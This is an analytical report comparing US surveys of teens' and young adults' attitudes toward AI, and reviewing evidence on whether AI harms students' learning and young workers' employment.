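Since 2021 Pew has regularly asked adults whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
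| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Older adults' concern then levelled off or fell, but young adults' concern rose by another 16 points between August 2024 and June 2026. Young adults had been the least concerned age group until 2024. The share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 19% in 2024 and 11% in 2026.

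Pew's adult forecasts for the country show the same turn. In August 2024 McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 adults about AI's impact over the next 20 years on "the U.S.", where the 2026 question had "society". These are the percentages who expected a negative impact:

| Age | On the US, August 2024 | On society, February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31 | 48 | +17 |
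| 30–49 | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| 65+ | 31 | 35 | +4 |

Only the youngest group's answers changed much, although the wording changed for everyone and some people may be more pessimistic about "society" than about "the U.S." Over the same period, the share of young adults who expected a positive impact fell from 21% to 14%.

The personal questions are harder to compare. In 2024 Pew asked adults whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them, without mentioning 20 years or offering a mixed answer. Among those under 30, 40% said harm, 33% said benefit and 26% weren't sure. Some people who would have given a mixed answer must have picked a side, so it would be wrong to conclude that the hopeful share fell from 33% to 20%.

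The ranking of the age groups is more informative, since adults of all ages answered the same question in each survey. In 2024, the share of adults who expected AI to benefit them personally fell with age, from 33% of those under 30 to 26% of those aged 30 to 49, 21% of those aged 50 to 64 and 16% of the oldest group. Very hopeful teenagers would have fit that pattern. By February 2026, however, adults under 30 were less likely than either middle group to expect a benefit.

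### Could the delay between the surveys explain it?

Young adults were becoming gloomier, and Pew surveyed them about four and a half months after the teens, so some of the difference must come from timing.

If young adults' views of AI's effect on society changed steadily from August 2024 to February 2026, about 44% would have been negative and 16% positive in early October 2025, when the teens answered. The gap between young adults and teens would then have been 18 points rather than 22 in negative answers, and 15 rather than 17 in positive ones, so the timing of the surveys would explain only a small part of it.

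Young adults' views may not have changed steadily. At the extreme, all of the change could have come after the teens answered. Young adults would then still have been negative about AI's effect on the country by 10 points in October 2025, as they were in 2024, while teens were positive about its effect on society by 5. That would leave a difference of 15 points, more than chance could easily produce. The extreme case is also unlikely, because young adults' concern had already risen by eight points between August 2024 and June 2025.

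### Similar experience, different prospects

Perhaps teens are more hopeful because most of them don't yet have to find a full-time job, pay rent or decide whether a degree is still worth the money.

Teens and adults under 30 are about equally familiar with AI, so familiarity doesn't explain why teens are more hopeful. Chatbots are used by 64% of teens and 66% of adults under 30, and 58% of teens and 61% of those adults have heard a lot about AI. But the two groups have different uses for it. A chatbot that can do a worksheet is simply helpful to a student, at least in the short run, while one that can write a junior employee's reports may also be a reason not to hire another.

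Teens do have a higher opinion of some of AI's abilities than adults had in 2024. They were more likely to say that AI would do better than people at customer service (32% to 19%) and songwriting (21% to 14%), though slightly less likely to say so about medical diagnosis (22% to 26%). This comparison is rough, because AI improved during the year between the surveys and the adult figures cover all ages. It is also weak evidence of hope, since someone who thinks AI is good at customer service may look forward to shorter queues or worry about call-centre jobs.

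Expectations about jobs support the stage-of-life explanation better. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in August 2024 to 73% in June 2026, the largest rise of any age group. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* links the mood to slower hiring of young white-collar workers, but cautions that AI causes fewer job losses than people think. Young adults may be overestimating the threat, but their fear would still make them less hopeful.

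Among the AI experts aged 18 to 29 whom McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 81% expected AI to benefit them and 13% expected it to harm them. So being in their twenties doesn't make people gloomy about AI if it seems likely to help their careers. But people who already like AI are more likely to work on it, and Pew's results represent only the experts who replied.

People in their twenties were also looking for jobs and paying rent in 2024, when they were the most hopeful adults about AI's effect on their own lives, so their stage of life can't have caused the change by itself. Something must have happened since then that affected young adults more than older ones. A harder search for a first job is a plausible cause.

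Another difficulty is that young adults no longer differ from most other adults in what they expect to happen to jobs. In June 2026, 74% of those aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64 also expected fewer jobs. Young adults might still be more worried if they think the jobs most at risk are the ones they are about to apply for. Pew asked about the number of jobs in the whole country, so the answers don't show whether young adults think this.

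Young adults differ from teens about as much on the question about society as on the personal one. If worry about their own prospects were the main cause, the difference should also be larger on the personal question. A bad job search could worsen someone's view of society too, but it would be surprising if the effect were just as strong.

Young adults' worries extend well beyond work. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, a few months before it surveyed the teens, for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Among adults under 30, 61% expected the increased use of AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 and over. Similarly, 58% of the younger group expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40% of the older group. Young adults were also more likely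 than the oldest group to be highly concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own (57% to 46%).

Adults in their twenties may be less hopeful partly because of their own experience with chatbots. In the February 2026 survey, 25% of adults under 30 said that chatbots help their creativity and 20% said that chatbots hurt it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among all adults, about twice as many said chatbots help as said they hurt.

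Pessimistic teens raised some of these worries too, but in answer to an open-ended question, so the figures don't show which group worries more.

Feeling powerless doesn't seem to explain young adults' gloom, either. Kennedy and colleagues found that 42% of adults under 30 felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over.

Low incomes can't fully explain young adults' pessimism about AI. In 2026, 32% of lower-income adults expected AI to be bad for them, compared with 24% of upper-income adults. Even if every adult under 30 had a low income, and income mattered as much at their age as at any other, 32% of them would expect AI to be bad for them, but the actual share was 37%. Party affiliation can't fully explain it either, because the share among Democrats and those who lean Democratic was 33%.

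Pew asked the adults about their work situation in the same survey, so it could test the stage-of-life explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, young adults who are out of work should be less hopeful than those with secure jobs, and 18-year-olds should resemble 17-year-olds more than 25-year-olds. Pew hasn't published either comparison.

### A more hopeful generation?

Today's teens may see AI differently because of when they were born. Researchers call this a cohort effect. The teens in the survey were between 10 and 15 when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while the adults under 30 were between 14 and 26. Many of the adults learned to write essays, chose a degree or trained for a job before chatbots could do much of the work. They may see AI as a threat to skills they have already learned, while teens can still choose what to learn.

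If teens are a more hopeful generation, they should remain more hopeful as they enter their twenties, but if they are hopeful because they are still at school, they should become gloomier once they start looking for work. A single survey of each group can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone who was 16 in 2025 was also born at about the same time.

Young adults' answers show, however, that a generation's attitude to AI can change quickly. The 18-to-29 group spans 12 years, so in the 18 months between the August 2024 and February 2026 surveys, about an eighth of its members turned 30 and left, and a similar number of people turned 18 and joined. Even if nobody who left was negative about AI's effect on the country and everybody who joined was, the negative share would have risen by only 12 or 13 points, less than the 17 that Pew measured. Since the real newcomers can't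 all have been negative, most of the rise must have come from people changing their minds.

The newcomers may even have slowed the rise. They were 16 or 17 in August 2024, not much older than the teens Pew surveyed a year later. If they were about as hopeful as those teens, the views of people already in the group must have worsened by more than the published figures suggest.

So a cohort effect may have made teens more hopeful at the start, but there is little reason to think it would protect them from whatever changed young adults' minds.

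### Do teens still feel this way?

The teens' answers were 14 months old by December 2026 and may no longer hold. Among young adults, negative views of AI's effect on the country exceeded positive ones by 10 points; 18 months later, negative views of its effect on society exceeded positive ones by 34 points. Pew's June 2026 figures for concern and expected job losses show no sign of a recovery.

Suppose teens' views have worsened as fast as young adults' views of society did, by about 1.3 points a month. After 14 months, the balance of opinion would have moved by almost 19 points. Teens' 5-point lead for hope about society would have become a lead of about 14 points for worry. Their 21-point lead for hope about their own lives would have shrunk to about 2, too small for a survey of this size to detect.

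This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The views of adults aged 30 to 49 hardly changed over the same period, and teens' views may have been just as stable. Some of the causes may not have affected teens who aren't looking for work. But they have older brothers and sisters who are, and they see many of the same headlines and videos as people a few years older.

Some of the teens have also moved into the less hopeful age group. Everyone who was 17 when Pew surveyed them has since turned 18, and some will have left home or started looking for a job. A new survey of 13- to 17-year-olds would exclude them, so it could find the same level of hope even if many of the original teens had lost theirs. Pew would have to survey the same people again to find out.

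## Do other surveys of young people find the same?

Other surveys mostly find the same. In the one with the question closest to Pew's about teens' own lives, 26% of US children aged 9 to 17 expected AI to be good for their lives, while 17% expected it to be bad. But that 9-point lead is less than half the size of the one Pew found, and nearly half of the children gave a mixed answer. Young people appear much gloomier or much more hopeful in some other surveys, largely because the questions were about something else.

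Pew hasn't published newer answers from teens to its two forecast questions. Its AI surveys in February and June 2026 covered only adults, and in August, McClain and Park cited the February report when they mentioned teenagers' worries about jobs.

### Which surveys can be compared?

Six surveys published in 2026 asked US teens about AI or their future. Three come from Common Sense Media, a children's media charity that also campaigns for AI safeguards. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) contains the closest match to Pew's personal question. In March, the charity announced the results of a separate poll of families (Common Sense Media, 2026), and in spring it ran its survey on schoolwork and skills.

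Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers teenagers and people in their twenties. Gallup produced it with the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education technology. The other two reports, Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) and Junior Achievement's *American teens are optimistic about the future and highly value real-world learning* (2026), come from non-profits that help young people prepare for work.

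| Survey | Ages | When | What it measured | Compared with Pew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media, AI use | 9–17 | March 2026 | AI's effect on their own lives | Agrees that more are hopeful than worried, but finds a smaller lead |
| Common Sense Media, families | 12–17 | Published March 2026 | Whether AI will benefit society | Probably agrees, allowing for the type of question |
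| Britebound | Teens | Published July 2026 | AI's effect on jobs and society | Agrees that mixed views are common, but finds many more teens unsure |
| Gallup | 14–29 | February–March 2026 | Feelings about AI, need for AI skills | Can't be compared |
| Common Sense Media, schoolwork | 13–17 | April–May 2026 | Skills that will matter in adulthood | Can't be compared |
| Junior Achievement | 13–17 | Published July 2026 | Their future in general | Can't be compared |

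### The closest match

For Common Sense Media's survey of AI use, the polling company SSRS questioned 1,204 children online from 18 to 26 March 2026. It reached them much as Ipsos reached Pew's teens, through parents on a panel that it recruits mainly from random postal addresses. The margin of error is 3.8 points.

SSRS asked the children what effects they expected AI to have on their lives "in the long term, once you are an adult". It had just asked them the same question about "the next few years". The table compares the answers, in percentages, with those to Pew's personal question.

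| Answer | Pew, next 20 years | Common Sense Media, as an adult | Common Sense Media, next few years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 36 | 26 | 26 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32 | 48 | 52 |
| Negative | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| No effects at all | Not offered | 8 | 8 |
| Not sure | 17 | Not offered | Not offered |

The 9-point lead for hope about adult life has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is probably real. It is 12 points smaller than Pew's 21-point lead, and chance alone would rarely make the two leads differ by more than about 7 points.

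Almost all of the difference between the two surveys is in how many young people are hopeful. If we leave out Pew's unsure teens and the children who expected no effects, 43% are positive and 18% negative in Pew's survey, compared with 29% and 19% in Common Sense Media's. The rest have mixed views.

The choice of answers probably accounts for part of this. Pew's milder positive answer was "somewhat positive", while Common Sense Media's only positive answer was "mostly positive". A teen who expects slightly more good than harm might find "mostly" too strong and choose the mixed answer. But "mostly negative" should likewise have drawn fewer responses than "somewhat negative", and the negative share didn't shrink. The wording therefore can't fully explain the difference unless something else made the children more worried.

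Age could explain part of the difference, since children aged 9 to 12 make up about 44% of the age range in Common Sense Media's survey. Common Sense Media didn't publish these answers by age. For its teenagers to have been as hopeful as Pew's, only 13 or 14% of the younger children could have been positive. That seems too low, even though younger children use AI less and children who use it less are less hopeful.

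The order of the questions may also explain why fewer of Common Sense Media's respondents were hopeful. Pew's teens had just made a forecast for society, which may have made their own prospects look better by comparison. Common Sense Media's published questions don't ask for a forecast for society. If this explains the difference, Pew's figures overstate how hopeful teens are about their own lives.

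The time horizon seems to matter little. The same children were three percentage points more likely to expect mostly negative effects in adulthood than in the next few years, but equally likely to expect mostly positive ones. The definition of AI doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Common Sense Media's definition listed chatbots, search summaries, image generators and learning tools, many of which children already use for fun or for homework. Thinking of these tools should, if anything, have made children more hopeful than Pew's definition did.

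Finally, the children answered more than five months after Pew's teens, and some of the difference could be a real loss of hope.

### What the closest match adds

Unlike Pew's survey, Common Sense Media's let children answer that they expected AI to have no effect on their lives, and 8% did. If 8% of the teens in Pew's sample also expected no effect, they could make up as much as about half of the 17% who were unsure, or a quarter of the 32% with mixed views.

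The survey also shows that children who use AI more often are more optimistic about its effects on their lives, a link that Pew's published figures don't show. Good experiences with chatbots may make teens hopeful, or children who already expect good things from AI may use it more. Even among frequent users, the mixed answer was the most common.

In Common Sense Media's survey of children aged 9 to 17, 25% of boys and 15% of girls said they knew a lot about how AI works, but boys did no better when tested with true-or-false statements. Boys may be more hopeful about AI partly because they feel more comfortable with it, whether or not they understand it better. Among teenagers who use AI, boys were also more likely than girls to use it for fun (94% to 80%). AI may seem less threatening to people who play with it than to those who use it mainly for homework.

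Many children of both sexes misunderstand AI, even as they forecast its effects. Some 42% thought that AI can tell true from false, and only 35% knew that it can't. Among those who said they knew a lot about AI, 37% got this right, hardly more than in the whole sample. A child who thinks AI checks its facts has one less reason to worry about misinformation, though this mistake doesn't make the child's forecast wrong.

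### What happens when teens have to pick a side?

In Common Sense Media's poll of families, over half of those aged 12 to 17 believed that AI will benefit society, while only 31% of the teens Pew surveyed expected it to have a positive impact on society. The two results may well be consistent, even though they appear to conflict.

Pew let teens say that they expected equal good and harm, and about a third did. The announcement of the family poll gives neither the exact question nor the possible answers. If the only choices were that AI will benefit society or that it won't, teens with mixed views had to pick one. The table uses the topline figures from Pew Research Center (2026) to show how much this can change the results.

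| Way of reporting the same answers | Society, % | Them personally, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, among all teens | 31 | 36 |
| Positive, among teens who were either positive or negative | 54 | 71 |
| Positive or mixed, among all teens | 65 | 68 |
| Negative or mixed, among all teens | 60 | 47 |

If all of Pew's teens had had to choose between positive and negative, and those with mixed or unsure views had split like the others, 54% would have been positive about AI's effect on society, which matches "over half". On the personal question, 71% would have been positive, and a headline could have said that seven in ten teens expect AI to improve their lives. But the mixed and unsure teens might not have split that way, since someone who sees good and harm as equal may be swayed by small things, such as which answer comes first.

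The last two rows show how easily either side could use Pew's data. Among teens, 65% expect AI to do society at least as much good as harm, and 60% expect it to do at least as much harm as good. The 34% with mixed views count towards both figures.

The family poll also asked about particular worries. Six in ten teens agreed that by the time they are adults, people will be so dependent on AI that they can't function without it, and 62% of the young people worried about its effect on creativity. Since over half expected AI to benefit society, at least 12% must have both expected this and worried about creativity. Teens can worry about one effect without having a negative view overall, so a survey that lists several possible harms can make them seem more pessimistic than Pew's did.

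People also tend to agree with statements they are given, especially when they aren't offered the opposite statement. The six in ten who agreed about dependence were responding to a ready-made prediction, while Pew's teens had to think of their own reasons.

Common Sense Media also asked parents, whom Pew did not ask for forecasts. Fewer than half of the parents expected AI to benefit society, and seven in ten agreed with the statement about dependence. More than half worried that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs. Teens are somewhat more hopeful than parents in this poll too, though the differences seem modest.

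### Why do only 18% feel hopeful?

Gallup reported the most negative results. It surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 from 24 February to 4 March 2026 and asked how much they agreed that AI makes them feel each of five emotions. Of those surveyed, 49% agreed that it makes them feel curious, 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful.

Gallup's 18% and Pew's 36% don't show that hope has halved, because the two surveys cover different ages and measure different things. Only about a quarter of the people in Gallup's age range are under 18. Gallup also asked about feelings, while Pew asked for a forecast, and a 15-year-old can expect AI to be somewhat good for them over 20 years without feeling anything in particular about it.

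People can also be nervous and excited about AI at the same time. In a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026), an average of 52% of people under 35 were nervous about it and 56% were excited. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% must have been both. Someone with both feelings could give Pew a positive, negative or mixed forecast, depending on which feeling they trust more as a guide to the future.

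In Gallup's survey, daily users of AI were much more hopeful and less anxious than people who never use it. Among daily users, 38% were hopeful and 28% anxious, compared with 2% and 60% among those who never use it. This is the same direction as Common Sense Media's finding about children, although here too people who dislike AI may be avoiding it.

*ai anxiety core*, a post in the newsletter The Up and Up, reports that in the Gallup survey, people aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over and are less anxious about it. This fits Pew's surveys, in which adults under 30 were much gloomier than teens.

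The difference on learning is similar but smaller. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of school students and 83% of adults in Gallup's survey thought AI was likely to make learning harder in the future. The 9-point difference is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 7 points. But 74% is still a large majority, which seems hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that few teens expect AI to be bad for them.

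Gallup's wording helps explain the difference. Gallup asked about "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster", which is a better description of a chatbot that does your homework than of one that tutors you. Its summary describes the result more broadly, as a belief that using AI tools will make it harder to learn. A student could think that shortcuts will harm people's learning and still expect to benefit from AI overall.

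### College and careers

Surveys about education and work mostly show that students expect to need AI. In Gallup's survey, 52% of school students agreed that they will need AI skills for college or other classes after high school, and 48% agreed that they will need them in their future job. Students could agree with both statements whether they welcome AI or dread it.

Gallup's published questions don't cover whether AI has changed students' choice of college course or career. But Gallup found that 59% of school students had talked to their parents about AI, and 57% of those, or about a third of all school students, had discussed its importance for future careers. About half of all school students had talked to their parents about how AI may affect the world.

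Britebound asked teens how they expect AI to affect jobs and society, and 45% expressed uncertainty. In Pew's survey, only 8% were unsure about AI's effect on society and 17% about its effect on their own lives. The difference may be partly because Britebound asked about two subjects at once. A teen who thinks AI will cure diseases and eliminate office jobs has an opinion on each subject but no simple answer for both. Effects on jobs may also be harder to predict than a general "impact", because teens know little about most occupations.

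Among teens in Britebound's survey with more definite views, mixed expectations were more common than either optimism or pessimism. Mixed answers were also the most common on Pew's question about society, at 34%, compared with 31% positive and 26% negative. But on Pew's question about teens' own lives, positive answers were slightly more common than mixed ones.

Teens can also be hopeful about their future for reasons unrelated to AI. A Junior Achievement survey found that 68% of those aged 13 to 17 felt optimistic or hopeful about their future, almost twice the share of Pew's teens who expected AI to be good for them. Ipsos collected the data for both surveys. Many of Junior Achievement's teens still worried about how AI would affect their job prospects, so a hopeful teen may expect to do well in spite of AI.

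In Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey, only 21% of teens put AI skills among the three skills that will matter most to them as adults. The charity reports figures of 18% for teens who use AI for schoolwork and 3% for those who don't. These are probably shares of the whole sample rather than of each group, because they add up to 21%, and the overall figure couldn't be higher than both groups' shares. Since 70% of teens use AI for schoolwork, about 26% of users and 10% of non-users would then have picked AI skills. Most users apparently see AI as a useful tool but don't think skill in using it will decide their future.

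AI may influence teens' plans more directly through the advice it gives. In the survey of children aged 9 to 17, 64% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had used it for advice on decisions about their future or goals. But across all ages, 75% of children said they would ask a trusted adult first for such advice, and 5% said they would ask an AI chatbot first.

### Which way did opinion move in 2026?

Teens have probably become a little less hopeful since Pew surveyed them, but nobody has published the figures that would prove it. Proving it would require asking people under 18 the same question about hope at least twice and reporting their results separately. The surveys that come closest each meet all but one of these requirements.

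Gallup repeated its questions about feelings but published the changes only for all ages combined. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who said AI makes them excited fell from 36% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. The share who felt angry rose by nine points, and the share who felt anxious hardly changed. Axios described this as a loss of excitement among "teens and 20-somethings", but the combined figures don't show whether the two groups differ.

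If those aged 14 to 17, about a quarter of the age range, had not changed their minds, the adults' excitement would have had to fall by about 19 points and their hope by 12 to produce Gallup's totals. Those are big changes for one year, but possible given how quickly adults under 30 turned against AI in Pew's surveys. Gallup (2026) also found in its separate survey for Bentley University that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026.

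Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys covered the same birth years, so respondents were about a year older in the second. The 2025 survey, described in *How American Youth View AI*, included nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28. Some people in this group will have left school or started looking for work between the surveys. If that makes people less hopeful, a small part of the fall in hopefulness comes from getting older rather than from a change in how people of any given age see AI.

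Among daily users of AI, hope dropped by 11 points and excitement by 18, which suggests that teenagers' excitement fell too. School students are more likely than the adults in the survey to use AI at least weekly, so they may well make up a larger share of daily users than of the whole sample. It would be surprising if they had stayed as excited as before while the average for daily users fell so far. This evidence is indirect, because Gallup doesn't say how many of the daily users were still at school.

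Answers to the questions that Gallup did repeat for school students alone moved the other way, but those questions weren't about hope. The share who expected to know how to use AI in their daily lives after high school rose by 12 points to 56%. Schools may have contributed to this, since the share of students whose school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and the share who could use AI tools on school computers rose from 36% to 49%. The share who thought they would need AI for college rose by five points, which could be chance.

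Over the same period, the share of young workers in Gallup's survey who thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits rose from 37% to 48%, while students became more confident in their AI skills. A question about risks and a question about one's own skills are too different to show whether attitudes sour when people start to compete for jobs, though the results would fit that idea.

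RAND's question about critical thinking is still the best repeated measure of worry among teenagers. Concern among high school students on that question rose by ten points during 2025. The question covers only one worry, though, and much of the rise may have come before Pew's survey in the autumn.

In Pew's survey in autumn 2025, 36% of respondents were positive, compared with 26% in Common Sense Media's in March 2026, which also suggests that hope fell. The negative shares are nearly the same, so if the whole difference were a real change, teens would have lost hope quickly without becoming much more worried. Differences in the surveys' wording and respondents' ages are at least as likely to explain the gap.

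Common Sense Media may eventually provide a proper trend. It calls its survey of children aged 9 to 17 the first in a series and plans to question new groups in later years. If it keeps the wording and publishes the answers by age, its next round will show whether teenagers are losing hope for their own lives or still see the same mixture of good and harm.

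## Are teens' two main fears, weaker thinking and lost jobs, coming true?

Both fears that worried teens named most often are partly coming true. Students who let a chatbot do their practice can learn less, and young people are falling behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work. But some AI tools have helped students learn, and economists disagree about how much of young workers' trouble comes from AI.

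### Better homework, less learning

To solve an algebra problem, a student has to recognise what kind of problem it is, choose a method, carry it out and check the result. Practising these steps makes them easier. If a chatbot does them instead, the student's work can look as good or better even though the student learns less, and neither the student nor the teacher may notice until there is a test without AI.

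The best-known demonstration is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it in 2025. The trial covered about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11 in autumn 2023 and took up four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

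One group practised with a plain chatbot based on the AI model GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. A second group used a tutor version, which gave hints based on guidance from teachers and withheld the answers. A third group practised without AI. All three then took a test without AI. The table compares the first two groups' results with the third group's, as reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

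| Group | Correct answers in practice | Score on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. If the students without AI had solved 8 of 20 practice problems, those with the plain chatbot would have solved about 12 and those with the tutor about 18. If the students without AI had then scored 60 out of 100 on the test, those with the plain chatbot would have scored about 50.

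In a version of the paper titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers suggest that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor version largely removed the harm, but students who used it learned no more than those who had practised alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found the same pattern more widely in its 2026 Digital Education Outlook. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD reported that students' gains with AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

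The Turkish trial covered one subject in one school and used a model that is now more than three years old. It tested what students had learned about particular maths topics, while the teens who answered Pew's survey had a broader worry, that people would lose the ability to think. A student can learn less algebra than a classmate without becoming worse at reasoning.

Even with AI, students need to know some maths to ask a sensible question and to learn the next topic. That is one reason to test them without AI, though some people would call this the wrong test because these students will have AI for the rest of their lives, just as their parents had calculators. PsyPost gives the usual reason, which is that AI models often produce false information and people need expertise to notice it. That reason gets weaker as models make fewer mistakes.

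### What have other trials found?

There are few good studies of how AI affects students. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated their review of research on AI in schools. They had collected 1,686 papers but judged that only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others describe how people use AI without testing its effects. Only 17 of the 42 studies of students' own use of AI included schoolchildren, and the rest were about university students and other adults.

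The evidence is growing quickly, though. In March, the review's first edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found just 20 such papers, none of which tested AI use by US schoolchildren. The update added five that did.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, although neither use has consistent effects. The table shows five of the trials with school students.

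| Students | How they used AI | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 344 aged 14–15, England | To study two texts | Taking notes | Understood and remembered less |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, US | For hints and explanations in maths practice | The same practice without AI | No overall gain on a later test |
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | In pairs, during maths lessons | Usual lessons | Scored 0.258 standard deviations higher |
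| 90 in grade 10, Taiwan | For questions and feedback on inquiry tasks | Feedback from classmates, or no help | Better at argument and critical thinking |
| 58 in high school, US | Through an interactive textbook with quizzes | A static digital textbook | Scored higher at once and 3–7 days later |

The large US trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues is probably the most relevant to American teens, because it took place in 20 ordinary schools. The AI tutor slowed students down, so they answered fewer practice questions. Reading a hint takes time, and students may learn no more from a good hint than they would have from another problem. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor improved results on one item they had practised, but not on the broader test.

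Google and Fab AI ran the trial in Sierra Leone, using Google's own Gemini. A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of the class ahead of about 60% of it, which is a lot for eight weeks. But the lessons with AI also included work in pairs, objectives set by the teacher and class discussions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Students who were already good at maths gained more.

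The Taiwanese trial is the most relevant to the fear about critical thinking, and its result was the opposite of what worried teens expect. The students used a study mode in ChatGPT that asks questions rather than giving answers. A trial of ninety students in one school is limited evidence, but the result counts against the idea that AI weakens thinking no matter how people use it.

Researchers have paid less attention to creativity, the other half of the fear. Walker and colleagues sort the outcomes that researchers measured into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic results, and social and emotional effects, with no separate category for creativity.

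AI may affect even students who never use a chatbot. In another Turkish trial, 193 teachers either received an AI assistant for a semester or taught as usual. The teachers mostly used it to write teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores didn't change overall, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

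### What happens when students decide for themselves?

In a trial, researchers choose the tool and usually how students use it, but students doing schoolwork at home can make those choices themselves.

Rismanchian and colleagues, in a study covered by the Stanford review, examined this using 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a maths platform for US students from fifth grade to college. Some ALEKS problems consist of text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, while others rely on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. When they later faced similar problems under supervision, their odds of answering the text problems correctly had fallen by about 25% compared with the graph problems. If 70% of answers had been right before, about 64% would be right afterwards.

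The researchers inferred chatbot use from the type of problem, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But a general decline in maths, from the pandemic for example, should have affected both types of problem. The study is probably the best evidence that some US students are learning less because of AI, although it includes college students as well as schoolchildren.

Students are poor judges of whether this is happening to them. In the English trial, they preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, even though those who used only the chatbot learned the least. Knowledge at Wharton reports that AI users in the Turkish maths trial, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. So the good ratings that teens in Pew's survey gave chatbots for schoolwork are little reassurance.

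This evidence also gives some support to hopeful teens, a fifth of whom wrote that AI would be good for learning or getting information. A teen who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and then tries the questions alone may well learn more, but the same teen might have the chatbot answer the whole worksheet the next evening. Pew's published questions don't distinguish teens who wanted an explanation from those who wanted the answer, and that difference may matter more than whether they used AI at all.

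### Are young workers losing out?

Three Stanford researchers started most of the current argument with a study first published in August 2025. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses ADP payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take on. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

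From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in 2022, there were now 89, whereas there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown like the rest:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

The 19% shortfall doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. The 19% also isn't comparable with the 13% in the first version of the study, which used a different method. With the new method, the shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it grew by four points in 11 months.

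Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Young people lost ground because employers hired fewer of them, not because employers dismissed more. So far, AI seems to be reducing hiring more than eliminating existing jobs. For a 15-year-old, that is worse than layoffs, because people who have jobs may keep them while those looking for a first job will find fewer openings.

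The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, which the researchers measured with data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young workers' employment showed no such pattern in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. The learning trials point to a similar difference between AI that replaces effort and AI that supports it, though employers and students choose between the two for different reasons.

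Skipping college doesn't seem to protect young workers. Among occupations with few graduates, employment also fell in those most exposed to AI, and the gap extended to workers as old as 30. Workers aged 18 to 21, the group closest to Pew's teens, show a similar pattern to the 22- to 25-year-olds, but the data include fewer of them and their figures fluctuate more.

### Is AI to blame?

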